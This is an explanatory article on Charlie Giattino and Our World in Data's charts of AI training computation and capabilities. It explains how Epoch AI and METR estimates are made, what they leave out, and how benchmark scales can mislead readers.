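# Charlie Giattino and Our World in Data's charts of AI computing power and capabilities

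## Charlie Giattino's role and how the AI charts are made

Our World in Data is a free online publication that charts large global problems and trends, such as poverty, disease, climate change and artificial intelligence. Max Roser, a professor at the University of Oxford, began work on it in 2011. According to Our World in Data's *How we're funded* (2024), researchers at Oxford edit the content, and a charity called Global Change Data Lab publishes it with money from foundations and readers. The site has 14,095 charts across 126 topics, according to its home page.

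Charlie Giattino leads communications at Our World in Data and is one of four named authors of its page on artificial intelligence. In 2022 he maintained its chart of training computation, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. The chart's data come from Epoch AI, a research organisation that catalogues AI models.

### From research to communications

According to his Our World in Data author page, Giattino earned a doctorate in cognitive neuroscience at Duke University and joined the organization as a researcher in 2020. His first articles there were about how to measure excess mortality during the pandemic and how far confirmed COVID-19 cases fell short of true infections. By the end of that year he had moved on to writing about how people spend their time and how working hours have changed over 150 years. He also co-authored the paper on the team's COVID-19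 vaccination database in *Nature Human Behaviour* (Mathieu, Ritchie and colleagues, 2021). An older copy of the Our World in Data team page lists him as a researcher whose topics include technology and health.

He later moved to operations and then to communications. Recent posts on his author page reflect the change, covering new ways to download data, a video about Roser, and how journalists use the site. In early 2026, Our World in Data's team page listed him as Communications & Outreach Manager. By June, the newsletter directory Reletter listed him as Communications Lead and a writer of *The OWID Brief*. The latest record of him in the role is a note he signed in that newsletter on July 17, 2026.

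### What Giattino did on AI

Giattino's largest credited work on AI is Our World in Data's topic page *Artificial Intelligence*, which he wrote with Roser, Edouard Mathieu and Veronika Samborska. It gathers the charts, links to the articles and explains why the subject matters. Some version of the page existed before 2023, since Julia Broden, a data analyst who is not one of the four authors, helped with it in 2022. On September 21, 2023, Our World in Data announced an updated page with 23 new charts and listed Giattino's name first. The topic page is the only AI item in a January 2026 copy of his author page.

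He is also credited on a much-copied 2022 picture, "The rise of artificial intelligence over the last 8 decades", which plots training computation since the 1950s. Phillips Library's *History of AI*, an online guide for students, reproduces it with a credit to Giattino, Mathieu and Roser. The picture first appeared in Our World in Data's *The brief history of artificial intelligence* (2022), which Roser alone signed. Roser thanks Giattino and six other colleagues for comments on drafts and help with the visualisations. In an endnote, he writes that "my colleague Charlie Giattino regularly updates the interactive version of this chart", using the latest data from the researcher Jaime Sevilla and coauthors. This is the most specific public statement about Giattino's AI work, and it describes him maintaining a chart of data that other people collected. Roser wrote it in 2022, so it doesn't show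 who updates the chart now.

Giattino's colleagues wrote the longer arguments that accompany the charts. Roser alone wrote the article on investment, *Artificial intelligence has advanced despite having few resources dedicated to its development* (2023). According to Our World in Data's publication feed, Samborska alone wrote "Scaling up", the January 2025 article on why larger inputs have made AI more capable. It would therefore be wrong to quote a forecast from one of Roser's essays as Giattino's view. The text of the topic page, however, is credited to all four authors.

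The order of those four names has changed. On a page that Our World in Data archived on April 17, 2026, the suggested citation began with Giattino. On the page for *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI*, with an archive date of November 2, 2026, it begins with Mathieu, and the topic page now has the same order. Both citations have the same title and year, 2023, so "Giattino and others (2023)" and "Mathieu and others (2023)" in two bibliographies may well be one work. Mathieu manages the team that produces the articles and charts, according to the staff biography on Our World in Data, and Giattino no longer works on research. That may be why the order changed, but this is a guess.

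*The OWID Brief* also carries short pieces on AI signed "Charlie", which run to a few paragraphs and mostly relay other people's findings. In Our World in Data's *Child deaths, LGBT+ rights, electric vehicle sales, stopping aspiring autocrats, and more* (2026), he reported that an OpenAI model had disproved a geometry conjecture Paul Erdős made in 1946. He noted that the model was a general reasoning model with no special training in mathematics, and suggested that the same abilities could speed up work in physics, engineering, biology and medicine. A month later, in *Global food trade, heat deaths, paying for CO2 emissions, and more* (2026), he summarised a working paper on people who ask chatbots on the social network X to check facts. The bots agreed with professional fact-checkers a little over half the time, while the fact-checkers agreed with one another 64% of the time.

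Giattino described a limitation of AI benchmarks that is relevant to reading the charts. Benchmarks are fixed sets of questions or tasks that researchers use to compare AI systems. In Our World in Data's *Urbanization, electric cars in Latin America, a 1,200-year climate record, and more* (2026), he wrote that they often cover narrow and well-defined tasks, and that it is hard to tell how the results carry over to the real world. He contrasted them with the AI Village, a project that gives AI agents their own computers and open-ended goals. In 2025 its agents raised $2,000 for charity and organised a gathering of 23 people in a San Francisco park. After days of simple misclicks, one agent published "A Desperate Message from a Trapped AI". Giattino reported the project team's conclusion that agents can already achieve real goals, slowly and with plenty of mistakes, and are improving quickly.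 A colleague, Bobbie, also wrote about AI in the newsletter, signing the note on AI in science in *Migration data tool, natural disasters, measles vaccines, and more* (2026).

### Units and scales

The charts of computing power count floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two decimal numbers, and a petaFLOP is a million billion (10^15) FLOP. Both units measure an amount of computation, while FLOP per second, often abbreviated to FLOPS, measures its speed.

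Parameters are the numbers inside a model that training adjusts. For example, a very small model might predict the price of a flat as *a* times its floor area plus *b*. It has two parameters, *a* and *b*, and each prediction takes two FLOP, one multiplication and one addition. Running it once over 1,000 flats takes 2,000 FLOP, and training needs further operations to work out how to adjust *a* and *b* after each error. Training computation therefore tends to rise with both the number of parameters, which increases the work per example, and the number of examples.

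The explanatory notes to Our World in Data's *Computation used to train notable artificial intelligence systems, by domain* make the same point about data and complexity. They also list parallel processing, the use of many processors at once, as a factor in the amount of computation, which could mislead readers. Splitting the work among more chips mainly reduces the time a training run takes. This makes larger runs practical but does not by itself add much to the number of operations in a given run.

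Readers need something to compare a benchmark score with, such as how well people do on the same questions. If a group of people averages 80 correct answers out of 100, the human baseline is 80. A system that answers 70 correctly is below that baseline, and one that later scores 85 has beaten the group's average.

Two further ideas describe growth. The doubling time of a quantity that grows exponentially is how long it takes to double. If that is *T* months, the quantity multiplies by 2^(12/*T*) in a year. A doubling time of six months gives 2^2, or fourfold growth a year, while one of 20 months gives 2^0.6, about 1.5-fold. These are the two rates that Roser gave in 2022 for training computation, with the slower one holding until about 2010 and the faster one after it. The gap between them widens enormously as the years compound:

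| Doubling time | Growth in one year | Growth in ten years | Time to grow 100-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 4-fold | about 1,000,000-fold | about 3.3 years |
| 20 months | about 1.5-fold | 64-fold | about 11 years |

The computation chart uses a logarithmic scale because a millionfold range would be illegible on an ordinary axis. Equal distances on this scale represent equal multiplications, so the steps from 1 to 100 and from 100 to 10,000 take up the same height, and 10 is halfway between 1 and 100. Steady exponential growth appears as a straight line, and a steeper line means a shorter doubling time. Very large differences can look small, however. In the 2022 picture, each grid line represents 100 times as much computation as the one below.

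### From a developer's paper to the chart

In *AMA*, a public question-and-answer session, Mathieu (2023) wrote that the team chooses problems that matter to the world and have enough good data, giving priority to subjects that others cover badly. An important AI trend can therefore have no chart because nobody has measured it consistently. Mathieu also wrote that funders neither decide nor review what the team publishes, though some grants are tied to a general output such as better coverage of democracy.

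The chart includes PaLM, a language model that Google's researchers described in a paper in April 2022. Sevilla and five colleagues had published their study of training computation a month earlier, so PaLM could be included only because they kept adding to their dataset. That dataset is now Epoch AI's. The chart uses Epoch's list of notable models, which meet at least one of its criteria, such as advancing the state of the art or being highly cited. The figures are estimates from the AI literature, "albeit with some uncertainty", according to the note under the chart.

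Our World in Data then downloads and processes the dataset. Part of the processing is converting FLOP to petaFLOP by dividing by 10^15. PaLM's training took about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, or 2.5 billion petaFLOP, the figure in Our World in Data's 2022 article. The chart shows PaLM as a single dot, with its date on the horizontal axis and its training computation on the vertical axis.

The number can be checked against other figures in the same article. Roser compares PaLM with AlexNet, an image-recognition system trained with 470 petaFLOP, more computation than any other system had used up to 2012. Dividing 2.5 billion by 470 gives about 5.3 million, or a little over 22 doublings in ten years. That is one every five and a half months, close to the six months Roser reports for the whole trend. In the endnote with this calculation, however, PaLM is first given as 2.7 billion petaFLOP, and then 2.5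 billion is used in the division. "More than 5 million times" is true with either figure, and the discrepancy would move the dot on the chart by less than a fiftieth of the gap between two grid lines. Even a twofold error would move it by only about a seventh of the gap. Readers can therefore trust the broad slope of such a chart more than the exact value of any one dot.

Each chart has a data page, which sets out its source, definitions and dates. For the computation chart, the Our World in Data page credits "Epoch AI (2025) – with major processing by Our World in Data". It does not itemise that processing, but it lists what processing can generally involve, such as converting units, calculating new indicators and rewriting descriptions, and links to documentation of the pipeline and its code. Other AI charts come with more detail about processing. For Our World in Data's *Annual scholarly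 publications on artificial intelligence*, the team adds up country figures into regional and world totals, leaving out countries that the source does not cover. For the chart on generative AI use, it copies the world figure from a Microsoft report, because a simple average of the country values would not reproduce it.

Importing data in this way takes a lot of work. In 2023 Mathieu complained that the team spent "heaps of time" on files that were hard to process, poorly documented or plainly wrong in places. The complaint was about data publishers in general, not Epoch AI.

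To judge how recent a chart's data is, readers need the last update, retrieval and next update dates on its data page, not just the year in the suggested citation. In the copy of April 17, 2026, the page for the computation chart lists a last update of March 12, 2025, a retrieval date of March 7, 2026 and a next update due in May 2026. The suggested citation gives the year as 2025, although the team retrieved the file in 2026.

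### Reuse and archived copies

Our World in Data publishes its charts, articles and data under the Creative Commons BY licence, so anyone may copy, distribute and republish them if they credit the source and the authors. Data from third parties stay under the original provider's terms, so anyone who wants to republish Epoch AI's figures also has to check Epoch AI's licence. An article page from March 2026 still included code in the open licence, but the site notice of August 12, 2026 puts the source code of Our World in Data's tools under a custom licence, which lets people read the code but requires permission to reuse it (Our World in Data, 2026).

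The live charts change whenever the team loads new data. For readers who need a fixed version, the site keeps archived copies, each with a date and time at the top and links to the previous and live versions. In November 2025 Our World in Data (2025) announced that other websites could embed archived interactive charts, which never update, and cited the German magazine *Stern* as one publication already doing so. A journalist who describes the highest dot on the computation chart can embed the archived copy so that the chart still matches the text after a larger model appears.

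## The chart of computation used to train AI models

Our World in Data has published two versions of its chart of training computation. "The rise of artificial intelligence over the last 8 decades", by Giattino, Mathieu and Roser, is a static chart from 2022, while the interactive version changes as Epoch AI adds models. Both show very fast growth, but the exact rate is less certain, and many of the newest figures are guesses about models whose developers disclose little.

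### The 2022 picture

Each circle in the picture is one AI system, placed by its date and its training computation, with gridlines 100-fold apart. Chism, in *Reproducing Rise of AI over 8 decades plot*, rebuilt the picture in code along with its captions. These are some of the systems, with the PaLM figure from Roser's article:

| System | Year | What it could do | Training computation |
|---|---|---|---|
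| Theseus | 1950 | find its way through a simple maze | about 40 FLOP |
| Perceptron Mark I | 1957–58 | tell cards marked on the left from cards marked on the right | 695,000 FLOP |
| Neocognitron | 1980 | recognise handwritten Japanese characters | 228 million FLOP |
| TD-Gammon | 1992 | play backgammon just below the best humans | 18 trillion FLOP |
| AlexNet | 2012 | recognise objects in photographs | 470 petaFLOP |
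| AlphaGo | 2016 | beat the Go champion Lee Sedol | 1.9 million petaFLOP |
| PaLM | 2022 | produce text and explain jokes | 2.5 billion petaFLOP |

PaLM's training used about 6 × 10^22 times as much computation as Theseus's, a difference of a little over 11 gridlines on the chart. Theseus, the first dot, is an odd entry because it was a robotic mouse that Claude Shannon built with relay circuits, which do not perform floating-point arithmetic. Its maze had 40 walls, and the figure of 40 FLOP seems to be a convention based on that number.

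### The study behind it

The data come from Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022), in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*. They collected 123 "milestone" systems. Each had to learn from data, come with experimental results and advance the state of the art, and also had to be notable in some way, for example through more than 1,000 citations. For models from 2020 onwards, which had had little time to gather citations, the researchers used their own judgement. They left out a few systems with unusually low computation for their time, then fitted straight lines to the logarithm of training computation:

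| Period and models | Number of models | Doubling time (95% range) | Growth per year (95% range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1952–2010, all | 19 | 21.3 months (17.0–29.3) | 1.5-fold (1.3–1.6) |
| 2010–2022, regular-scale | 72 | 5.7 months (4.3–9.0) | 4.3-fold (2.5–6.9) |
| September 2015–2022, large-scale | 16 | 9.9 months (7.7–17.1) | 2.3-fold (1.6–2.9) |

To get the ranges, they repeated each fit on 1,000 random resamples of the data and multiplied every estimate by a random number between 0.5 and 2. A few months' difference in doubling time compounds into a large difference in growth. Over ten years, computation grows about 2 million-fold with a doubling time of 5.7 months, about 10,000-fold with 9.0 months, and about 250 million-fold with 4.3 months. A second fit over the same years, with 77 regular-scale models, gave a narrower range of 5.1 to 6.2 months.

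The boundaries between the eras are partly a matter of judgement. Sevilla and colleagues found that the slope of the trend changed around 2010, without a sudden jump. They preferred 2010 as the boundary over 2012, the year of AlexNet, because earlier networks were already as deep, ran on graphics chips or beat the previous best results. For the large-scale era, they first picked out by eye the systems that seemed to stand above the rest, starting with AlphaGo, then chose a statistical threshold that would select them. They wrote that they were "not confident in the distinction" between large-scale and regular-scale models.

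Roser's article gives only the first two doubling times, roughly 20 months and six months. That is a fair simplification, but it leaves out the slower growth that the study found among the largest models.

### PaLM and AlexNet

Roser's 5.3 million-fold ratio between PaLM and AlexNet implies a doubling about every five and a half months if the two systems were ten years apart. The real gap was about nine and a half years, from AlexNet's competition win in September 2012 to Google's publication of PaLM in April 2022, which gives a doubling time of about 5.1 months. The endnote's higher figure for PaLM raises the ratio to about 5.7 million, which adds only a ninth of a doubling.

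This calculation uses only the two end points, so it measures the trend poorly, although the ratio is correct as a comparison of the two systems. AlexNet belongs to the regular-scale trend, whereas PaLM's computation puts it among the large-scale models, which started about 100 times higher. If that jump accounts for a factor of 100 in the ratio, the remaining factor of 53,000 is 15.7 doublings, or about one every seven months.

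### How Epoch AI chooses and estimates

Epoch AI's *Inclusion*, part of the documentation for its database, requires reliable evidence that a model exists, a learning component and actual training. A purely theoretical design does not qualify. Epoch AI then marks a model as notable if it meets any of these criteria:

- it has over 5,000 citations
- its training cost over $1 million in 2023 dollars, or 1% of the cost of the most expensive model so far if that is more
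- it has over a million monthly users
- it was the best model of its time at a task of genuine interest
- it has comparable historical significance, or staff judge it equally notable for another reason.

When a model comes in several sizes, Epoch AI prefers the version that used the most computation.

If a developer reports the training computation, Epoch AI enters that number. Otherwise, it prefers to count the operations, as described in its *Estimation*. Running a network on one example takes about two operations per parameter, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. For many models, training computation is therefore about 6 × parameters × examples × passes through the data.

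Epoch AI uses the first transformer, the 2017 design behind today's language models, as an example. Its developers trained it on 7.5 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Counting layer by layer gives about 310 million FLOP per token to run the model, and so about 930 million per token to train it. The total is 7 × 10^18 FLOP, or 7,000 petaFLOP. The shorter formula, with all 213 million parameters, gives 9.6 × 10^18. Most of the difference comes from 62 million parameters in tables that turn tokens into numbers. Epoch AI counts these tables as needing no arithmetic.

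A second method multiplies the number of chips by the training time, the chips' top speed and the share of that speed they achieve in practice, typically 30–50% in large runs. OpenAI reported that training the larger version of ImageGPT, an image model, took the equivalent of one V100 chip running for roughly 2,500 days. At a top speed of 1.25 × 10^14 FLOP per second and 30% utilisation, that comes to 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP. When only the cost is known, Epoch AI can estimate the hardware time by dividing the cost by the price of renting chips, as it did for the language model Mistral Large.

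For models with almost no published details, Epoch AI estimates training computation from benchmark scores. For each benchmark, it fits a curve of score against computation using models whose computation is known, then uses that curve to estimate the computation for a given score. When Epoch AI tested this method on models with known figures, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, and the estimate for DeepSeek-v2 was 4.6 times too high. These dots can't be used to show that computation predicts benchmark scores, because Epoch AI calculated them from those scores.

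Epoch AI gives each model a confidence label that stands for a 90% range. The third column of this table shows the full width of that range on a chart with gridlines 100-fold apart. The last column shows how long the largest models, growing 5-fold a year, would take to grow by the error in one direction.

| Label | Range either way | Full width on the chart | Equivalent growth |
|---|---|---|---|
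| Confident | 3-fold | about half a gap between gridlines | 8 months |
| Likely | 10-fold | one gap | 17 months |
| Speculative | 31-fold | one and a half gaps | 26 months |

Epoch AI gives GPT-4 as an example of a Speculative estimate. Its central figure is 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, so the 90% range runs from about 7 × 10^23 to 6.5 × 10^26, but the chart shows only a single point. The label also covers parameter count and dataset size, and reflects whichever figure is least certain, so a model with well-documented computation can still have a low-confidence label.

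### The interactive chart in late 2026

In April 2026, the interactive chart showed training computation in petaFLOP and coloured the dots by domain, such as language or vision. By December, Our World in Data's *Notable AI models* had put three charts on one page. Readers can choose training computation, parameters or training data for the vertical axis, and can change what the colours represent. Computation is now shown in FLOP. The team retrieved the data on November 26, 2026, although the page still gives March 12, 2025 as its last update.

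One colour setting separates figures that developers reported from those that Epoch AI estimated. This is an improvement, but it does not show how accurate each figure is. "Estimated" covers both careful counts based on a published design and guesses based on benchmark scores, as well as a few models for which Epoch AI has not recorded a method. The chart also counts all operations equally, whether they use 32-bit numbers or the shorter, less precise 16-bit numbers that modern chips often use.

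Samborska's *Scaling up* (2025), an Our World in Data article, reports that since 2010 training data doubled every nine to ten months, parameters about every year and computation about every six months. These rates are roughly consistent. If computation is proportional to parameters times data, then doubling parameters and increasing data 2.3- to 2.5-fold each year should increase computation 4.6- to 5-fold a year, compared with the 4-fold increase implied by a six-month doubling time.

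The largest model at the time of Samborska's article had used 50 billion petaFLOP. A high-end graphics card running at full speed would need about 45,000 years to perform that much computation. The figure matches Epoch AI's estimate for Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra. An Our World in Data text that Human Progress reposted compares that model with AlexNet and finds a 100 million-fold increase in 11 years, or one doubling every five months.

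According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated on November 5, 2026, the computation used to train frontier language models has grown 5-fold a year since 2020 (90% range 4- to 6-fold), doubling every 5.2 months. The largest known training run, for Grok 4, a language model from Elon Musk's company xAI, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. This is 200 times as much as PaLM and about a billion times as much as AlexNet, so Grok 4 would sit just over one gridline above PaLM in the 2022 picture.

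### Selection, start dates and the largest models

Notable models are not a random sample. In June 2026 Epoch AI's whole database had 215 models from before 2010 and 3,306 from 2010 onward, and the early ones came mainly from textbooks and reviews. The slow trend before 2010 is therefore fitted to a small number of famous systems. Coverage of today's smaller models is also sparse. Epoch AI thinks the number of published models trained with around 10^23 FLOP could easily be four times higher than its projections, which count only notable models.

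The cost criterion could steepen a trend through all the dots. Expensive models usually use a lot of computation, so some models are on the chart because of the quantity it plots. The cost threshold can also rise as the most expensive model gets more expensive. Both effects matter much less for the top edge of the chart, since the largest known models would probably qualify anyway.

The choice of start date has little effect on the estimated doubling time. Sevilla and colleagues found a doubling time of 5.6 months for all models from 2010 onward and 5.7 months from 2012 onward. Moving the end of the early era from 2009 to 2011 changed its doubling time from 21.3 to 19.6 months.

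The choice between all models and only the largest matters more. For 2016–2022, the doubling time was 6.7 months for all models and 10.7 months (95% range 7.9 to 25.6) for the large-scale group. The computation used by record-setting models doubled every 7.5 months after 2015 when the researchers left out two versions of AlphaGo, and grew noticeably more slowly when they included them. The researchers warned against relying on records because a few extreme projects can dominate the trend.

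This also helps explain why earlier estimates of the doubling time differed so much. Amodei and Hernandez at OpenAI found 3.4 months for 2012–2018, using 15 systems. Lyzhov later found more than two years for 2018–2020, because GPT-3 used only 1.5 times as much computation as AlphaGo Zero had three years earlier. Sevilla and colleagues argued that both studies used too few systems and treated two trends as one.

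They also said that the apparent slowdown among large models might be noise. Epoch AI's later data support this, with the computation used to train frontier language models doubling every 5.2 months since 2020. The comparison is not exact, because the large-scale group also included game-playing systems, but a lasting slowdown to a ten-month doubling time now looks unlikely for that period.

### Less disclosure

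The top of the chart depends on what companies choose to publish. In 2025 Epoch AI listed 33 models that had probably used at least 10^25 FLOP in training. It rated only nine of the estimates as high-precision. Eight models, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, had no numerical estimate. Our World in Data's computation chart cannot plot models without one, so some of the most important recent systems may be missing.

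Errors in the estimates would have to be in a consistent direction to change the trend much. If the figures for 2020 were right and those for 2026 were all three times too high, growth over those six years would be about 4.2-fold a year instead of 5-fold. That is a meaningful correction, but growth would still be very fast.

Missing models are harder to correct for. In September 2025 the RAND Forecasting Initiative asked, in *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025), whether anyone would reach 10^27 FLOP before June 2027, and cited Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4 as the largest so far. At 5-fold growth a year, a run twice that size would be expected about five months after Grok 4. Yet Epoch AI's summary of its findings, which is recent enough to link to polling data from July 2026, still lists Grok 4 as the largest known run. Either developers have done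 larger runs without publishing enough to identify them, or growth in the largest final runs has slowed. The 5-fold rate is an average since 2020, so it can't show which explanation is right.

Some evidence supports the second explanation. Epoch AI concluded that GPT-5 used less training computation than its predecessor, GPT-4.5. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Kaplan published a record of how well Anthropic's models predict text after their first stage of training, and noted that laboratories rarely share such data. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), most Claude models released that year used less than 10^26 FLOP, which is a fifth of Grok 4's total.

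The news surprised some close observers. backslashN (2026) discussed it in *backslashN's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, where another user, Vladimir Nesov, had guessed that Anthropic's Opus 4 models took about 3 × 10^26 FLOP to train. After the news, Nesov halved an estimate of the hardware involved, from 50,000 chips' worth to 25,000. Nesov also pointed out that the word "most" doesn't rule out Anthropic's largest models having used more.

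### What training computation leaves out

The chart cannot show that better algorithms let developers get the same performance from less computation. For example, MuZero, a 2019 system on the 2022 chart, played Go, chess and shogi at a superhuman level without anyone telling it the rules. It used 48,000 petaFLOP, about a fortieth of what AlphaGo had needed for Go alone, but the chart shows only the difference in computation.

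Grok 4 may be an example of the reverse. It had more pretraining data than any earlier model, but Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that assessments did not find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5. Some people suspect that it lacked other companies' algorithmic improvements. Roser's article partly answers this objection, but only for those who read beyond the chart. It names algorithms and data as the other two main drivers of AI's abilities, and says in an endnote that the computation needed for a given performance has fallen exponentially.

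The figures also cover only the final training run. Developers run many experiments first, and may train a model several times to find good settings. Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 probably took more computation in total to develop than GPT-4.5, even though its final run was smaller. A lower dot on the chart can therefore represent a model that took more computation to develop.

The chart also excludes the computation a model uses each time someone runs it after training. This omission matters more for recent "reasoning" models, which do extra computation before they answer. Samborska mentions this computation in connection with OpenAI's o1, but none of the page's three measures captures it. Epoch AI now tracks it separately. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) announced estimates of how much computing capacity five leading developers devote to research, training and running models.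 In November 2026 Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported that the capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold.

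## The charts of what AI systems can do

Three of Our World in Data's charts measure AI's abilities instead of the resources that go into it. One compares AI with people on 12 benchmarks, another shows the share of hard mathematics problems that models solve, and a third tracks the length of software tasks that AI systems can complete. The three use different scales, so a steep rise means something different on each.

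### Test scores relative to human performance

Douwe Kiela and colleagues drew the original version of the first chart for *Dynabench* (2021), which argued that AI was outgrowing fixed tests within a few years of their release. In 2023 Kiela and three colleagues added a new set of language tests in Contextual AI's *Plotting Progress in AI*. Their figures are the source for Our World in Data's *Test scores of AI systems on various capabilities relative to human performance* (2024), which covers 12 benchmarks from 1998 to 2023. The data page lists the dataset under the 2021 paper's title, but the later scores are in the 2023 article.

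The benchmarks have different scoring systems. To put them on one scale, the researchers set human performance at 0 and the first AI score at −100 (−1 in their own version):

plotted value = 100 × (score − human score) ÷ (human score − first AI score)

This agrees with the formula Contextual AI published. But the "first" score is the best baseline in the paper that introduced the benchmark, which may not be the first score any AI system achieved. Speech recognition researchers usually report error rates, where lower is better, so the sign of those scores has to be reversed. The published explanation leaves out this step.

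Suppose the first AI system scored 60 and people score 90. A later score of 75 is halfway between them, so it is plotted at −50, while a score of 93 is plotted at +10. In the table below, the human score stays at 90 and only the first AI score changes.

| First AI score | Where 75 plots | Rise on the chart from 75 to 90 | Where a perfect 100 plots |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | −25 | 25 points | +17 |
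| 60 | −50 | 50 points | +33 |
| 70 | −75 | 75 points | +50 |

The same improvement looks three times as steep when the first score is 70 as when it is 30. The date on which a line crosses zero doesn't change, because it depends only on the human score, so crossing dates are better evidence than slopes. Roser concedes in an endnote to his 2022 article that the apparent speed depends partly on when researchers began comparing machines with people. If they had started testing language understanding much earlier, progress on it would look slower.

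The slopes also reflect two ways of testing. After GPT-3, researchers increasingly tested general models with few or no examples of a task, instead of training a system for it. Kiela and colleagues noted that this makes the newer curves somewhat less steep.

The labels also need care because Our World in Data's team replaced each benchmark's name with the name of an ability. "General knowledge tests" is a single benchmark, MMLU, and "Math problem-solving" is a set of grade-school word problems. "Complex reasoning" is BBH, or BIG-Bench Hard, a selection of tasks on which earlier language models did worse than people. In 2023 it was the only one of the new language tests on which AI was still well short of the human score. Since its creators picked the tasks for being hard for AI, this result is weak evidence that complex reasoning in general comes later than other abilities. If the line crosses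 zero, that would mean only that AI has matched people on BBH.

On December 3, 2026, the data still ended in 2023, although the metadata file, Our World in Data's *Test scores of the AI relative to human performance* (2024), has a change date of August 2026. The team last updated the data on April 2, 2024, and plans the next update for January 3, 2027. The file marks the figures as non-redistributable and names Contextual AI as the copyright holder, so the site's open licence doesn't cover them.

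AI has moved well beyond these tests. In a May 2026 newsletter headed "RIP classic reasoning benchmarks", included in Epoch AI's *AI in math*, Greg Burnham argued that new tests would have to give up at least one of four features: text-only questions, short tasks, easy grading and human experts who outperform AI. In September, Epoch AI launched a benchmark of 68 Erdős problems that were unsolved in August. Kiela's scale would not work for this benchmark because it has no human score to set at zero.

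### FrontierMath

Our World in Data's *Share of FrontierMath problems solved correctly by AI models* (2026) shows the percentage of problems each model solves, also without a human baseline. The team added the data in early February 2026 from Epoch AI, whose benchmark consists of original problems by expert mathematicians. The chart covers the 300 problems in Tiers 1 to 3, which typically take a specialist hours, though the hardest take days. It leaves out Tier 4, which has another 50 exceptionally difficult problems.

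A model gets one point for a correct final answer and zero for anything else. Nobody grades the reasoning, so a correct answer from a faulty argument gets full credit. The model submits its answer as a short Python function and can run Python code while it works, so the score measures mathematical ability with the help of a computer. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, the model must submit an answer once it has used 660,000 tokens.

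When Epoch AI introduced the benchmark in 2024, the best models solved under 2% of the problems. By mid-2026 the comparison site LLM Stats listed GPT-5.4 at 47.6% and GPT-5.2 at 40.3%. Our World in Data last updated the chart's data on August 19, 2026, but the newest model in the file dates from May 28. The file has about 100 entries, and many are the same model with different settings, so a dense cluster of points can come from only a few models. GPT-5.2, for example, appears four times, with different amounts of reasoning effort.

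In May 2026, Epoch AI reported in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the benchmark's problems. A month later, it released a second version. Of the original 350 problems across all four tiers, it had corrected 135 and removed 12, or 42% in total. The second version has 295 problems in Tiers 1 to 3.

These errors lowered the highest possible score. If a third of the problems were unanswerable or had wrong answers in the key, a perfect mathematician would have scored only about 67%, and GPT-5.4's 47.6% would be about seven tenths of the maximum. Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* reports that the corrections raised scores across the board and left the rankings broadly similar. Our World in Data's chart probably shows the old scores, because its description still refers to 300 problems and every model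 in the file predates the second version.

OpenAI paid for the development of FrontierMath and has exclusive access to some of the problems. Our World in Data discloses both facts beside the chart and notes that OpenAI's own models are among those tested. OpenAI's involvement is a reasonable cause for suspicion, but Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports a result that counts against that suspicion. GPT-5.2 Pro solved 5 of the 28 Tier 4 problems that OpenAI had access to and 10 of the 20 that Epoch AI had held back. If OpenAI had trained the model on the problems it could see, the model would more likely have done better on those. However, the test was small and covered a tier that the chart omits.

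GPT-5.2 Pro's total of 31% on Tier 4 was a record at the time. In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported a score of 98% on the same tier. The latest points on Our World in Data's chart therefore greatly understate what AI can now do in mathematics.

### The length of software tasks

In May 2025 Our World in Data published *The length of software tasks AI systems can do on their own* as a Data Insight, its short format of one chart and a few paragraphs. The article reports that before 2023 the best AI systems could do only tasks that take people about 10 seconds, such as selecting the right file. By 2025 they could do 20-minute tasks, such as finding and fixing bugs, with an 80% success rate. If the pace continued for a few years, AI systems might manage tasks that take people "days or even longer".

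The data come from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and cover 170 tasks in software engineering, machine learning and related fields. METR measures an AI system's time horizon, which is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate. A task's length is how long it takes skilled people, not how long the AI works. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

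To estimate a horizon, METR first pays professionals to do the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs the AI system several times on each task. The next step, as Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains, is to fit an S-shaped logistic curve that predicts the chance of success from the logarithm of the human time. The curve can be written as

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (*t* ÷ *T*)^*b*)

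where *t* is the time the task takes people, *T* is the 50% horizon and *b* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. A task of length *T* has a 50% chance of success. For an 80% chance the task has to be shorter by a factor of 4^(1/*b*).

OpenAI's o3 had a 50% horizon of 1 hour 32 minutes and an 80% horizon of 20 minutes, according to METR figures collected by tdo (2025) in *tdko's Shortform* on LessWrong. The 50% horizon is 4.6 times the 80% horizon, so *b* is about 0.9. Because the curve is symmetrical on a logarithmic scale, o3's 20% horizon must be 4.6 times its 50% horizon, or about seven hours.

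That symmetry is a weakness because the curve, with only two adjustable numbers, cannot fit short and long tasks separately. METR (2026) warned that when a model gets better at very long tasks, its estimated 80% horizon can fall, since the whole curve flattens. Results on individual tasks also vary more than a smooth curve would show. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

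### How reliable the horizons are

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025), METR's original paper, found that time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, possibly faster in 2024. Later analysts have found this growth rate easier to defend than the individual horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran the analysis with the uncertainty in the human times included, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But a consistent error in those times, as large as the typical difference between people, would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

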